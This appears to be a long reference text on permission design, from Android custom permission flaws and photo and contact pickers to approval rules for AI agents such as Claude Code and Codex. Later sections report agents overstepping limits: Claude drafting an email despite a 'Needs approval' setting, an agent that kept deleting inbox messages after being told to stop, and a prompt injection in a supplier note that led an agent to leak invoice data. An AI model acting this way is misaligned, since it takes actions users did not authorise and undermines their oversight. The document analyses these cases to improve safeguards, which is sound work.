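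Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the bad development practices of Android custom permissions in the wild*, analysed 83,085 apps from seven app markets and found that more than 26% had at least one of nine bad practices. The possible consequences ranged from failed installations to another app taking control of a component.

### Who owns a name?

Android identifies a custom permission by its name, and any developer can choose any name not already in use on the phone. Google recommends starting the name with the app's package name, as Ridgeline does, but Android doesn't enforce this. In the 2024 study, 17% of the apps that defined custom permissions had at least one that didn't follow the recommendation.

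Up to Android 4.4, two apps from different developers could define the same permission, and the system used the level set by whichever app the user had installed first. CommonsWare's *Vulnerabilities with Custom Permissions* (2014) called this "first one in wins" and warned that it left apps open to attack. If another app had already defined a permission with the same name as Ridgeline's and set its level to normal, Ridgeline's stricter level would have had no effect. According to Li and colleagues, Google at first did not accept this as a flaw and replied that "this is the way permissions work".

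Google changed the rule later that year. According to Android Developers' *Android 5.0 Behavior Changes*, only one app on a phone can now define a given permission, unless the others are signed with the same key. Android refuses to install a second developer's app that defines the same permission. It also rechecked existing apps when a phone was upgraded to Android 5.0, so people could lose an app they already had.

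The new rule stopped an app from quietly overriding the level another app had set, but the first app to define a permission name could still block the rightful owner's app from being installed. CommonsWare welcomed the fix in *Custom Permission Vulnerability and the 'L' Developer Preview* (2014) but pointed out that it made custom permissions much less useful between apps signed with different keys. Google advises developers of such apps to define the permission only once, in the app that offers the shared component.

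The rule also covered only apps that were on the phone at the same time. When the user removed an app, its permission names became available again.

### Permissions that outlived their definitions

Tuncay and colleagues examined how Android handled custom permissions after it began prompting users for permission while they used an app, and found two serious flaws. Both arose because Android treated custom permissions like its own. Google rarely removes or redefines a built-in permission, and does so only in a new Android release. But a developer can change a custom permission in any app update, and the permission disappears when the user removes the app that defines it.

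The first flaw arose when a custom permission changed from normal to dangerous. Android granted the dangerous permission without a prompt because it wrongly treated the change as an old app's update to the rules of Android 6, when the system carries over the permissions that the user accepted at installation. Because apps could put custom permissions in Android's own groups, they could also gain built-in permissions from the same group. A malicious app could have obtained any of Android's dangerous permissions, including the camera and microphone, without the user's approval.

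The second flaw let an app keep a permission after the permission's definition had disappeared. If another developer's app later defined a permission with the same name, Android applied the old approval to the new permission, even when the new one had the signature level.

The researchers used this to read the medical records stored in CareZone, a health app with more than a million downloads, and to start calls through Skype, which had more than 500 million. Both apps protected these functions with signature permissions, as Google recommends.

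Google acknowledged that both flaws were severe and fixed them in Android 10. It fixed the first by preventing an update from changing a custom permission's level from normal or signature to dangerous.

### What 40,000 automated tests found

Li and colleagues had found a way around Google's fix, so they suspected that more flaws remained. They built a program called CuPerFuzzer that installed, updated and removed test apps and upgraded the operating system on a phone, all in random sequences. After each sequence, it checked whether a test app held a permission it should not have.

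The program ran 40,195 tests on four Pixel 2 phones over about 13 days. In 2,384 of them, or about 6%, an app obtained a dangerous permission without the user's approval. Many of these cases repeated one another. The researchers reduced them to 30 distinct sequences and traced those to four faults in Android's design:

| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| When the operating system took over a permission's name, apps that held the old permission kept it | 1,904 |
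| Apps kept a permission after its definition had disappeared | 401 |
| Android's record of a permission differed from the definition in the app | 48 |
| Two lists in the system disagreed about permission groups | 31 |

Faults that random testing triggered more easily produced more cases, but they were not necessarily more severe. The most common fault gave apps one built-in permission, for detecting physical activity such as walking. The rarest could give an app 30 dangerous permissions, because one of the lists put them all in the placeholder group `UNDEFINED`.

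Google's earlier fixes had introduced two of the faults. Researchers had shown that an app could claim the name of a permission that a future Android release would define. Google then made the operating system take over such names during an upgrade, but it didn't withdraw the permission from apps that already held it. Google's fix for the flaw with changing levels, which Tuncay and colleagues had reported, was also incomplete. When an app update changed a permission's level, Android kept the old level in its records, but it adopted the new one from the updated app when the phone restarted.

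Google rated all four faults as high severity. Li and colleagues concede that some of the attacks would be hard to carry out, because the victim would have to remove and reinstall an app. The researchers did not obtain a signature permission in any test, and they found no way around the certificate check Android makes before granting one.

### Two proposed redesigns

Tuncay and colleagues proposed separating custom permissions from built-in ones. Cusper, their modified version of Android, doesn't let apps put custom permissions in Android's own groups. It also adds a code derived from the developer's signature to each custom permission's name, so two developers could use the same name without Android confusing their permissions. Neither would have to change their app.

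The researchers tested the design with a formal model, which describes the permission system precisely enough for a program to search it for violations of basic rules. In the model of ordinary Android, the program found that apps could break two such rules by getting dangerous permissions without the user's approval and by using components without authorisation. It found neither violation in the model of Cusper. This is good evidence for the design, but the search covers only cases up to a chosen size, and the real code can differ from the model. Cusper caused no noticeable slowdown on a phone.

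Li and colleagues objected that Cusper would require extensive changes to the operating system, go against Google's decision to manage all permissions in the same way, and leave inconsistent records in place. They proposed two rules instead. Android should withdraw a permission from every app that holds it if the permission's owner, group or level changes, and the system's record of a permission should always match the definition in the app that owns it.

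The two proposals could work together. Withdrawing outdated approvals deals with the cause of most of the faults. Separate groups would limit the damage from any that remained, because a mistake with Ridgeline's route permission couldn't give another app the hiker's location.

Google has adopted some stricter rules. According to Android Developers' *Compatibility framework changes (Android 12)*, an app that targets Android 12 can't be installed if it puts a permission in an undefined group. Apps can share a custom group only if they are signed with the same certificate. Li, Diao and Gao note that Android 12 also rejects an app that defines the same permission twice with different details.

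Google's guide still recommends putting custom permissions in Android's own groups because this simplifies the prompts. The guide describes groups as affecting only how permissions appear to the user, but groups have also determined whether an app gets a permission without a prompt.

### Wrong ratings and wrong records

The developers of CareZone and Skype rated the risk correctly, but Android still let another app in because of poor records of permission names, definitions and approvals. The disputes over names and all four faults from the automated tests had the same cause. However careful developers were, only Google could have prevented these problems, by linking each name to its owner and cancelling approvals that no longer matched the permission's definition.

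If Ridgeline's developer forgets to set a permission's level, it stays at normal, and even a system with perfect records will give the hiker's routes to every app that requests them. Li, Diao and Gao suggest clearer guidance and more warnings in Android Studio, Google's programming tool, and urge developers to check the templates they copy.

Undefined permissions involve both problems, since the developer makes the mistake and Android lets a stranger claim the unused name.

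Google could also change the default protection level for custom permissions. It has already changed the default for a related setting, which controls whether other apps can reach a component. Android used to open many components automatically if they were set up to respond to certain requests. Developers whose apps target Android 12 or later must now state whether such a component is open, but they can still omit a custom permission's protection level.

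## Can choosing a photo or contact replace a permission prompt?

When someone picks a photo to send, they show that they want the app to have that photo. If the operating system controls the screen where they choose, it can treat the choice as approval and skip the prompt. This works for many things people do with apps, but it can't cover background access or tasks that need all of someone's data.

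### Approval through the user's own action

Roesner, Kohno and colleagues developed this idea for phones, desktop computers and browsers in their 2012 paper *User-Driven Access Control*. They argued that existing systems had to interrupt people because the systems couldn't detect what people were doing inside an app. The system couldn't detect that a user had just tapped a camera button, so it had to show a prompt asking whether the app could use the camera.

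Their solution was the access control gadget, a button or other control that appears inside an app but belongs to the system. (Security researchers also call this trusted UI, one of four ways of granting a permission.) Suppose Ridgeline, the invented hiking app, used a gadget to photograph trail signs:

1. Ridgeline asks the system to put a camera gadget at a certain place on its screen.
2. The system gives that area to the camera's resource monitor, a trusted program that draws the button and is the only one that can operate the camera.
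3. The hiker taps the button, and the kernel tells the monitor about the tap and which app it belongs to.
4. The monitor takes the picture, and the kernel passes it to Ridgeline.

Ridgeline never controls the camera, so it can't save the approval and take a picture later, when the phone is pointing somewhere else. For a video, access lasts until the hiker stops recording or closes the app. An app that needs two things at once, such as a photo and the location where the user took it, can use a combined gadget. The system offers only a fixed set of combinations so that an app can't put access to everything on the phone behind one button.

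### How the system knows the tap is genuine

A tap is good evidence of consent only if the user could see the gadget and meant to tap it. In this design, an app can't alter a gadget's appearance. If anything covers part of the gadget, the system greys the gadget out and ignores taps. The gadget must also stay fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds before it works, so an app can't put one under the user's finger just before a tap.

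The tap must come from a physical device such as the touchscreen, and no app can generate input for another. These rules would block the combination of overlays and automatic taps that Fratantonio and colleagues later used to take over Android phones. They would also seem to block accessibility services that press buttons for people who can't, although the design lets the kernel recognise voice commands.

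A fake gadget is harmless because tapping it grants no access. An attacker does better by disguising the purpose of a real one. Roesner and colleagues describe a noughts and crosses game that uses location gadgets as its circles, so that people share their location by playing. They argue that attackers can trick people with prompts too, and that a developer who did this would be showing clear criminal intent.

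Developers usually want buttons to match the rest of their app, so the design lets them adjust details such as colour and size but not redraw the button. In the Android apps the researchers examined, 73% of the relevant buttons and other controls differed from a common form only in colour or size.

An earlier system let apps draw their own copy and paste buttons, and relied on a trustworthy label beside the cursor to show what each button really did. When the researchers tested this on 139 people, 61% said they hadn't noticed the label, and the false buttons fooled participants in 87% of attack trials.

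### How well did the design do?

The researchers built gadgets into an experimental operating system. Adapting Microsoft Word to use them took about 145 lines of code.

To estimate the security benefit, the researchers reviewed 631 published flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers and found 70 that concerned access to people's data or devices. They judged that their design would have prevented 36 of the 44 in Chrome (82%) and 25 of the 26 in Firefox (96%). These figures come from analysing the flaws, not from attacking the prototype.

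They also used 100 of the most popular Android apps from November 2011 and recorded why each one used resources such as the camera or contacts. They found 143 uses:

| What the access was for | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| Something the user had just done in the app | 62% |
| A task on a schedule, such as a regular backup | 8% |
| A feature that needed permanent access | 8% |
| Advertising or another side purpose | 8% |
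| Unknown | 14% |

For their intended features, 91 of the 100 apps needed access only in direct response to the user. The researchers thought four more could do without permanent access if users could approve a schedule or if the system displayed the data for the app. That left five that needed permanent access. The researchers seem to have assumed that none of the unexplained uses needed it.

A survey of 186 people, most of them men, suggested that gadgets would match users' expectations. Most thought that an app couldn't use the camera or send a text before they pressed the relevant button, and that it shouldn't be able to. Android at the time let an app do either as soon as the user installed it with those permissions. People were less concerned about apps accessing their location.

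### From file choosers to photo pickers

File choosers were the first widely used form of this idea. On a traditional desktop computer, a program can open any of the user's files, and the chooser is only a convenient way to find one. Experimental systems instead let programs open only the files the user picked. By 2012, Apple and Microsoft had adopted a similar approach in Mac OS X Lion and Windows 8.

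Apple introduced its current photo picker in iOS 14 in 2020, and Google introduced one for Android in 2022. In both, the app opens a system screen that shows the user's pictures, and receives only the ones the user selects.

A picker doesn't need all of a gadget's protections. Ridgeline can design its own "Add photo" button, and can even open the picker without a tap, because opening it reveals nothing. The hiker grants access by selecting a picture on the system's screen, and can close the picker without choosing any.

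### The Android Contact Picker

Contacts took longer on Android. iOS apps can let users pick a contact without requesting permission, as robingenz (2026) notes in the app developer guide *Google Play Contacts Policy 2027 for Capacitor*. Android had a similar feature, in which an app opened the phone's contacts app for the user to choose somebody, but according to Android Authority, the screen varied between phone makers and allowed only one contact at a time.

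The older method also returned very little. If the user picked a person, the app could read the name but not the phone number or email address. It could ask the user to pick a single phone number instead, but a developer who wanted several details about one person had to request permission to read the entire contact list.

Google announced a replacement in March 2026 in *Contact Picker* (Walker, 2026). Suppose the hiker wants to invite some friends on a walk. Ridgeline opens the picker, requests email addresses, and sets a limit of five people. The hiker searches the list and chooses two friends. Android then gives Ridgeline temporary access to those two friends' email addresses. Ridgeline doesn't get their phone numbers or any other contacts.

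The developer decides which details to request about the people the user chooses to share. The app can also keep the data after its temporary access ends. Walker advises developers to save the selected details immediately because the access will expire.

The Contact Picker works only on Android 17 or later. On those phones, the system automatically opens it for many apps that use the older method. The photo picker is available on many more phones because Google made versions for those running Android releases as old as 4.4.

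Android 17 also introduced a location button that comes closer to the original gadget. *Boosting user privacy and business protection with updated Play policies* (Manuel, 2026) describes it as a single tap that replaces the permission dialogs for one-time uses of precise location, such as finding a shop. The button would suit Ridgeline for tagging a photo with its location, but not for a map that follows the hiker all afternoon.

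### Changing contacts

Reading and changing contacts carry different risks. An app with Android's `WRITE_CONTACTS` permission can change any contact in the background. *Android is locking down permissions* (Schenck, 2026) gives the example of an app that replaces saved details with false ones so that a scammer can pose as a relative.

For Android 18, Google plans a screen where users add or edit one contact at a time, so apps that only need this won't need the permission. Apps that change many contacts at once will need a separate permission, `MANAGE_CONTACTS`, which Google planned to introduce in Android 17's second quarterly update. Tim (2026), in *Android 18*, names diallers and spam blockers as apps that could still request broad access, and doesn't expect Android 18 to be released publicly until well into 2027.

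This is partly a stricter version of something developers could already do. Android Developers' *Modify contacts using intents* explains how an app can open a form in the contacts app, where the user enters a new contact and taps Done. Because the user sees the entry before saving it, the app doesn't need permission to write. But an app with `WRITE_CONTACTS` could skip the form.

### Why the Play store had to intervene

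Roesner and colleagues foresaw that if developers couldn't customise a system gadget, they might request permanent access just to design their own. Android's contacts permission gave developers this option. With it, Ridgeline could build a chooser in its own colours and put the hiker's regular companions at the top.

That screen might look much like the system's picker to the hiker, who would tap the same two names, but Ridgeline would already be able to read everyone else's details. Users could hardly see the benefit of the safer screen, so developers had little to gain by switching to it.

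Google therefore used store policy to limit broad access, starting with photos. In October 2023 it introduced a rule that apps targeting Android 13 or later could request access to all photos and videos only if a system picker wasn't enough for their main function. The rule became fully mandatory on 28 May 2025, about three years after Google introduced the photo picker.

Google announced a similar rule for contacts in April 2026. It set a deadline of 28 October but later moved it to 27 January 2027. Apps that target Android 17 or later will be able to request the whole contact list only if the Contact Picker can't support their main function. Developers who want to keep broad access must name the feature that needs it and explain why the picker isn't enough. According to Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives*, having a custom contact chooser is not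 an acceptable reason, and inviting a friend, sharing a file or choosing whom to pay typically isn't either.

Uses that can qualify include backup, call screening, keyboards that complete names, AI assistants, and matching a user's contacts with people already on a service. Path offered this matching feature when it was collecting address books. A social network could therefore still get the full contact list if Google accepted its declaration and the user agreed.

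Developers can also put off the change by targeting Android 16, which the contacts rule doesn't cover and the store currently accepts for updates. They can also get an automatic 30-day extension, according to robingenz. The rule doesn't apply to `WRITE_CONTACTS` or to apps from outside the store.

### Access that no tap can approve

In *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* (2017), Micinski, Votipka and colleagues examined how often apps use data in direct response to the user. They modified 150 popular free apps to record what the user did and when the app used a protected resource. They called a use interactive if it came straight after a related action, such as tapping a contacts button, or if it was the main purpose of the screen, such as location on a map.

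Apps used the microphone, camera, calendar and shared storage almost entirely in this way. Their use of contacts, location, text messages and calls was mixed. They mostly used Bluetooth, account lists and phone-state information in the background, a category that in this study included uses with no clear link to what the user was doing on screen.

Some background uses had good reasons, such as synchronising contacts, waiting for a text message with a registration code or, in one app, taking a picture after someone entered the wrong passcode three times. Many background uses of location had no obvious purpose, even in apps that used it sensibly elsewhere. The sample excluded games and many apps that the researchers' tool couldn't handle, so the pattern may not hold for less popular or malicious apps.

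The researchers then showed 961 people in the United States slideshows of two invented apps, a coffee shop finder and a fitness tracker. After each short sequence, they asked whether the app would use the microphone, location or contacts. When the person in the slideshow had tapped a related button, 90% of participants thought the app definitely or probably would. The share was 72% when a notification appeared and 25% when the app used the resource in the background without any sign.

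Seeing an app use data after a tap didn't make people more likely to expect it to use the same data in the background later. This supports Wijesekera and colleagues' objection to asking only on first use. Micinski and colleagues suggest dropping separate prompts for resources that apps mostly use interactively, and asking separately about background access, perhaps when the app opens. A request at launch did make people more likely to expect background use.

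The survey measured what people expected, not what they would have allowed, and its buttons were always accurately labelled. Its results so far support treating a tap as approval only if the system can guarantee what the button does, as it can with a gadget or picker.

Roesner and colleagues proposed a scheduling gadget for some background tasks. A user could approve a backup every 12 hours, for example, and the app would have access only at those times. Other tasks depend on events that nobody can schedule. A spam blocker may have to compare an incoming number with all the user's contacts before the phone rings, which leaves no time for the user to choose anything.

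## How should the way of asking be matched to the risk?

Prompts, pickers and automatic grants each suit only some permissions, so *How to Ask for Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) proposed choosing the method separately for each permission. Most platforms at the time used one method for everything. Android listed 124 permissions at installation, while iOS used prompts for only two.

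### Why attention comes first

The proposal starts from a psychological model of how people answer closed questions. Sometimes they read the question, recall what they know and decide. At other times they barely take it in and follow a simple rule, such as pressing the button that made the last box go away. Repetition pushes people towards the simple rule, an effect called habituation. It carries over to similar-looking warnings, so needless prompts also make important ones less effective. In their talk, Felt and colleagues cited a study in which 95% of participants consented to fake versions of the prompt that Windows shows before a program changes the system.

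They concluded that a platform should use people's attention only for permissions with severe consequences and should avoid interrupting their work with security questions.

People who supervise AI agents may become habituated too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on the code became 22% less frequent between the first tenth and the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. The agents may have improved over the seven months of the study, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

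Other people turn off prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 of the 290 reports it analysed to users who had let an agent do everything without asking, when the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session.

### Four ways to grant a permission

Felt and colleagues rank four methods of granting permission by how little user attention they need. The best is an automatic grant with an audit trail. The platform doesn't ask, but it records which app did what, so a user who dislikes a new wallpaper can see which app changed it, restore the old one and remove the app. *When it's better to ask forgiveness than get permission* (Thompson, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) took up this idea of attributing actions to apps.

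Trusted UI comes next. It includes the system-controlled buttons and pickers described earlier, as well as review screens, where the user can edit a calendar entry before an app adds it. People pay attention to these because using them is part of their task, but trusted UI can't cover actions the user doesn't start.

A runtime dialog works for almost any permission, but it interrupts people and soon becomes repetitive. It also fails if nobody is there to answer. An install-time warning lets people approve an action in advance, but it looks like the licence agreements that people skip, so Felt and colleagues treat it as a last resort.

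### Five questions

To choose a method, a designer answers these questions in order and stops at the first yes:

1. Can the user undo the action with minimal effort? If so, grant the permission automatically.
2. If an app abused it, would the result be merely annoying? If so, grant it automatically.
3. Did the user initiate the request? If so, use trusted UI.
4. Can the user alter the action? If so, use trusted UI.
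5. Does the action need to work without the user's immediate approval? If so, use an install-time warning. If not, use a runtime dialog.

Recording sound, for example, is hard to undo and can be worse than annoying, but the user normally starts the recording, so trusted UI is the suitable way to ask. The judgements about annoyance came from the survey of 99 risks described earlier.

A weakness of this order is that a designer who finds that an action is easy to undo never considers how much harm it could do before someone undoes it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies agent tools by how far people can recover from their effects. It warns that an action can cause serious harm before anyone makes up for it, so it doesn't treat reversibility as a substitute for severity.

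### Applying the questions to phones

The researchers combined permissions from Android, iOS, Windows Phone and Mozilla's web platform into a list of 83, then chose a method for each:

| Method | Share of permissions |
|---|---|
| Automatic grant | 55% |
| Trusted UI | 23% |
| Runtime dialog | 16% |
| Install-time warning | 6% |

More than three quarters of the permissions therefore needed no interruption. These shares count kinds of permission, not how often apps use them, and they depend on how the list is divided. In the slides for the talk, the shares were 60%, 21%, 11% and 7% of 76 permissions.

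Some choices required new designs. A camera button works for a snapshot but not for a cycling app that takes a picture at regular distances. The researchers proposed that such an app use the trusted video button, with a notification that flashes until the app stops taking pictures.

The researchers also tried the 20 most popular free iPhone apps and worked out what users would see under the new scheme. Each app would show an average of 0.25 runtime dialogs and 0.6 pieces of trusted UI, and no app would show more than one dialog. Three apps would have needed changes. The evaluation was preliminary, and nobody used a phone built this way. It suggests that prompts would be rare, but it didn't test whether people would read them, and the researchers called for a full usability study.

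Felt and colleagues proposed granting notifications automatically, because unwanted ones are only annoying. That choice has not held up well, as Google began requiring approval for notifications in Android 13. They had warned that automatic grants would frustrate people if many apps had a reason to abuse them.

### Six agent tools

The procedure can also sort an agent's tools. The assignments below and the changes suggested after them are this reference's own reasoning and are untested.

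| Tool | Easily undone? | Merely annoying? | User-initiated? | Alterable? | Needed without immediate approval? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the display theme | Yes | | | | | Automatic grant |
| Read a calendar | No | No | Yes | | | Trusted UI |
| Draft an email for review | Yes | | | | | Automatic grant |
| Send an email | No | No | No | Yes | | Trusted UI |
| Delete files permanently | No | No | No | No | No | Runtime dialog |
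| Run a payment overnight | No | No | No | No | Yes | Install-time warning |

The user can quickly undo an agent's theme change and can delete a draft it wrote that nobody else has seen. The runtime should record both the theme change and the draft so that the user knows the agent made them.

Suppose the user asks an agent with access to their calendar, "What am I doing on Thursday?" Reading an appointment can't be undone, and a medical one may be sensitive. But the user asked for the information, so a picker could give the agent only Thursday's entries.

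If a user asks an agent to arrange a meeting with Priya and the agent decides on its own to email her, a review screen lets the user correct the wording or recipient before pressing Send. iOS already handled text messages from apps this way in 2012.

Suppose an agent runs short of storage and proposes to erase an old backup. It should ask with a dialog, because the user didn't request the deletion, there is nothing to edit, and the agent can wait for an answer. If it instead proposed a list of files and let the user untick some, a review screen would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts show whether an action can be reversed and give stronger warnings when recovery would be difficult.

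Suppose a user wants an agent to buy a concert ticket if the price falls overnight. The user will be asleep, so they have to approve the purchase in advance. On a 2012 phone, approval in advance meant a warning at installation. For an agent, a better time to ask is when the user sets the task, because they know then what they want to buy and how much they will pay.

Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards, notes that today's payment systems assume a person is present at checkout. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, allows them when the user is absent. The user approves limits in advance, and the agent may then complete any purchase that fits them. AP2 recommends that the approval expire as soon as the task allows. The agent may try again only after a rejection, which prevents it from using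 one approval for several purchases. AP2 also forbids using an AI model to run the consent screen. Trusted UI for agents needs the same rule, because an attacker who had manipulated the model could otherwise change what the user sees.

Redesigning a tool can make its action reversible. If the deletion tool moved files to a recycle bin, the user could restore them and the agent wouldn't need to ask. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools with three parts, one that saves whatever an undo will need, one that carries out the action, and one that reverses it. It lists external email and payments among the few operations that can't be reversed. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds a category for actions that the user can't undo but can make up for, such as by sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification.

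Undoing an agent's action can do damage even when the undo works. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file, they removed the agent's edit but also erased changes somebody else had made since. People also disagree about what counts as recoverable. With help from an AI model, Sufi reviewed the draft ratings of 148 tools and agreed with only about half.

### Did the user initiate the call?

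On a phone, a tap on the camera button starts one action. With an agent, the user starts a task and the model chooses the tool calls, so "user-initiated" could describe all of them or none. If it describes all of them, a request to arrange a meeting would also cover reading the user's private messages.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) report that they set the permission to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, but Claude created an email draft without asking. When questioned, it said it had inferred permission from their request. This was a mild case, and the procedure would have allowed the draft anyway, but the same inference could cover actions that the user can't undo.

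Asking users to approve every call doesn't reliably separate the actions a task needs from those that go beyond it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group had to approve every action and allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. Permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading recent bank transactions were each allowed by about a third of this group. Nothing real was at stake, and some of the extra actions were arguably useful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed.

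The smallest change is to replace "Did the user initiate the request?" with "Does the user's request require this call, with these inputs?" If the user has asked about Thursday, reading Thursday's appointments passes this test, but reading the whole year's doesn't.

Some evidence suggests that software can answer this question. In the same experiment, a model that was given the task and a neutral description of each action flagged all seven unrequested actions for approval, along with three that the task needed. This result comes from one fixed set of decisions on a short script, with no attacker trying to mislead the model. People who saw these prompts still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, so a prompt should probably state that the action goes beyond the request.

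For long tasks, the user could approve a plan rather than each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* names the coding agent Devin among systems that do this. Once the plan is approved, a runtime could treat calls within it as initiated by the user and ask again when the agent departs from it.

### When data has already left

The table lists reading a calendar as impossible to undo, but a designer could reasonably call it reversible, since reading leaves the calendar unchanged. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings put 62% of 536 tools in a "no effect" class, and their suggested policy lets an agent use those tools without asking. The harm comes later, if the agent sends what it read to someone else.

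Someone at the 2012 workshop asked whether designers now had all the tools they needed. Felt replied that one remaining problem was what happens to data after it leaves the phone, according to David Barrera's summary of the discussion in *7th USENIX Workshop on Hot Topics in Security (HotSec '12)* (2012).

It would help to change the first question slightly, to "Can the user undo this action and anything the agent could then do with the result?" An agent that can't send data anywhere could read the calendar automatically. If the agent can send data, the runtime could still allow the read, but it would have to stop later calls from sending the data out without approval.

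Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that works much like this. After an agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29 of those actions, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have asked before 18. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard added only nine prompts to those from the simpler rule, although both asked about 1.6 times per run. It caught the 11 additional attacks only because it treats fetching a web page as a possible leak.

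The guard can't help if the user wants to keep data from the agent's own provider. Michael and Roesner point out that agents running in the cloud send their input to the provider's servers. In that case, a picker has to protect the data before the agent reads it, by limiting what the agent gets.

### When harmless calls add up

Moving one email to the bin is easy to undo, but moving 3,000 may be hard to undo because the user has to find the few that mattered before the bin empties. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop.

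The smallest change that would account for repeated calls is to apply the first two questions to all the tool's actions during the task, including the pending call. The runtime would keep a running total and switch from automatic approval to a dialog at a set number of deletions or amount of money. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but the runtime could enforce it without relying on the model to retain an instruction.

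A total doesn't catch different calls that are harmful only in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead it into copying the full invoice rows into a file, then asking to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable. In *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, sequences of individually plausible actions caused harm in an average of 21% of runs, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6% depending on the model.

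For these cases, the runtime needs to record where the contents of each file came from and apply the questions to the combined effect. Hossain and colleagues tested how to present this to 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
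| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, users approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and they took twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. A runtime should show this screen only for calls that exceed the limit or involve data the user has restricted, because using it for every call would soon exhaust the attention the procedure is meant to save.

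## How do agent systems group tools for approval, and what do they borrow from phones?

Coding agents have the best-documented approval rules, because they can run commands and change files on a developer's own computer. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini in Android Studio, the assistant in Google's programming tool, each let some calls run silently and stop for others:

| Agent and setting | Runs without asking the user | Asks the user |
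|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual mode | Reading files, read-only commands | Most edits, other commands and network access |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reading, edits in the project folder, and whatever a second model approves | Calls the user has marked "ask", and others after repeated blocks |
| Codex, `on-request` policy | Work inside its sandbox | Anything that goes outside the sandbox |
| Gemini in Android Studio | Common commands such as `ls`, where it already has read access | Kinds of access the user hasn't yet approved |

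### What does a lasting approval cover?

When a developer asks Claude Code, in manual mode, to fix a failing test, it reads the project's files without asking permission but prompts the developer before running the tests with `npm test`. According to Anthropic, the developer can approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts for commands that begin the same way, switch to auto mode, or refuse. The second option saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same project. An approval to edit files ends with the session.

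Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. Android's permission groups had no such limit, so one answer could cover permissions the user had never seen. But Claude Code's command rules match the text of a command, and a differently worded command can run the same program. Anthropic therefore warns that a rule refusing a command isn't a security boundary around the program.

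In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans, and it has since extended the default to the rest. A second model, the classifier, now reviews calls that are neither plainly harmless nor covered by a saved rule. By default it blocks calls that would, for example, send sensitive data to outside addresses or permanently destroy files that existed before the session. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

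Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input, so text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. The input includes the user's messages, and the classifier treats an instruction such as "don't push" (don't upload the code) as a limit. Claude Code can lose that limit when it condenses a long conversation, so a user who wants a guarantee has to save the limit as a rule.

OpenAI's Codex has a sandbox, which determines what it can technically do, and a separate approval policy, which determines when it must ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that network access is off by default and that the operating system usually confines Codex to the current project. As on Android, most work happens inside the sandbox and approvals are for exceptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has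 to configure each new capability.

Codex users can also have a reviewer agent handle the working agent's requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI keeps the two separate because the working agent, under pressure to finish its task, may treat approval as an obstacle.

Gemini in Android Studio comes closest to Android's grouping. Google's *Manage agent permissions* recommends "Allow" for one-time tasks and "Always allow" for repeated work the user trusts. Approving a broad permission, such as writing files, also approves all related sub-tools. Users can review their permissions in the settings, but the page doesn't list which sub-tools each one includes. Someone who approves a small edit may not realise how many other calls they have also approved.

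### How often do people say yes?

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic suggests that reviewing prompts can become a habit, though it notes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that the reviewer isn't paying attention. OpenAI reports that Codex's reviewer agent, which doesn't tire of prompts as a person might, approves around 99% of the requests it sees.

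Dangerous commands are a better test. Hyrax reports Anthropic's data from a trial in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and testers may take less care than people protecting their own work. Still, the decline within a session is what we would expect from research on habituation.

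Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes and 3% of individual prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts. But developers must reject some plans because they want a different design, so the gap overstates how much more safety they get from reviewing plans.

### Approval classes from OAuth scopes

Many services that agents use have already sorted their functions into bundles. When someone connects an outside program to their Google account, they sign in on Google's page and approve one or more scopes, each covering a set of functions. Google then issues a temporary token that works only for those scopes, and the program never receives the password. This arrangement follows a standard called OAuth.

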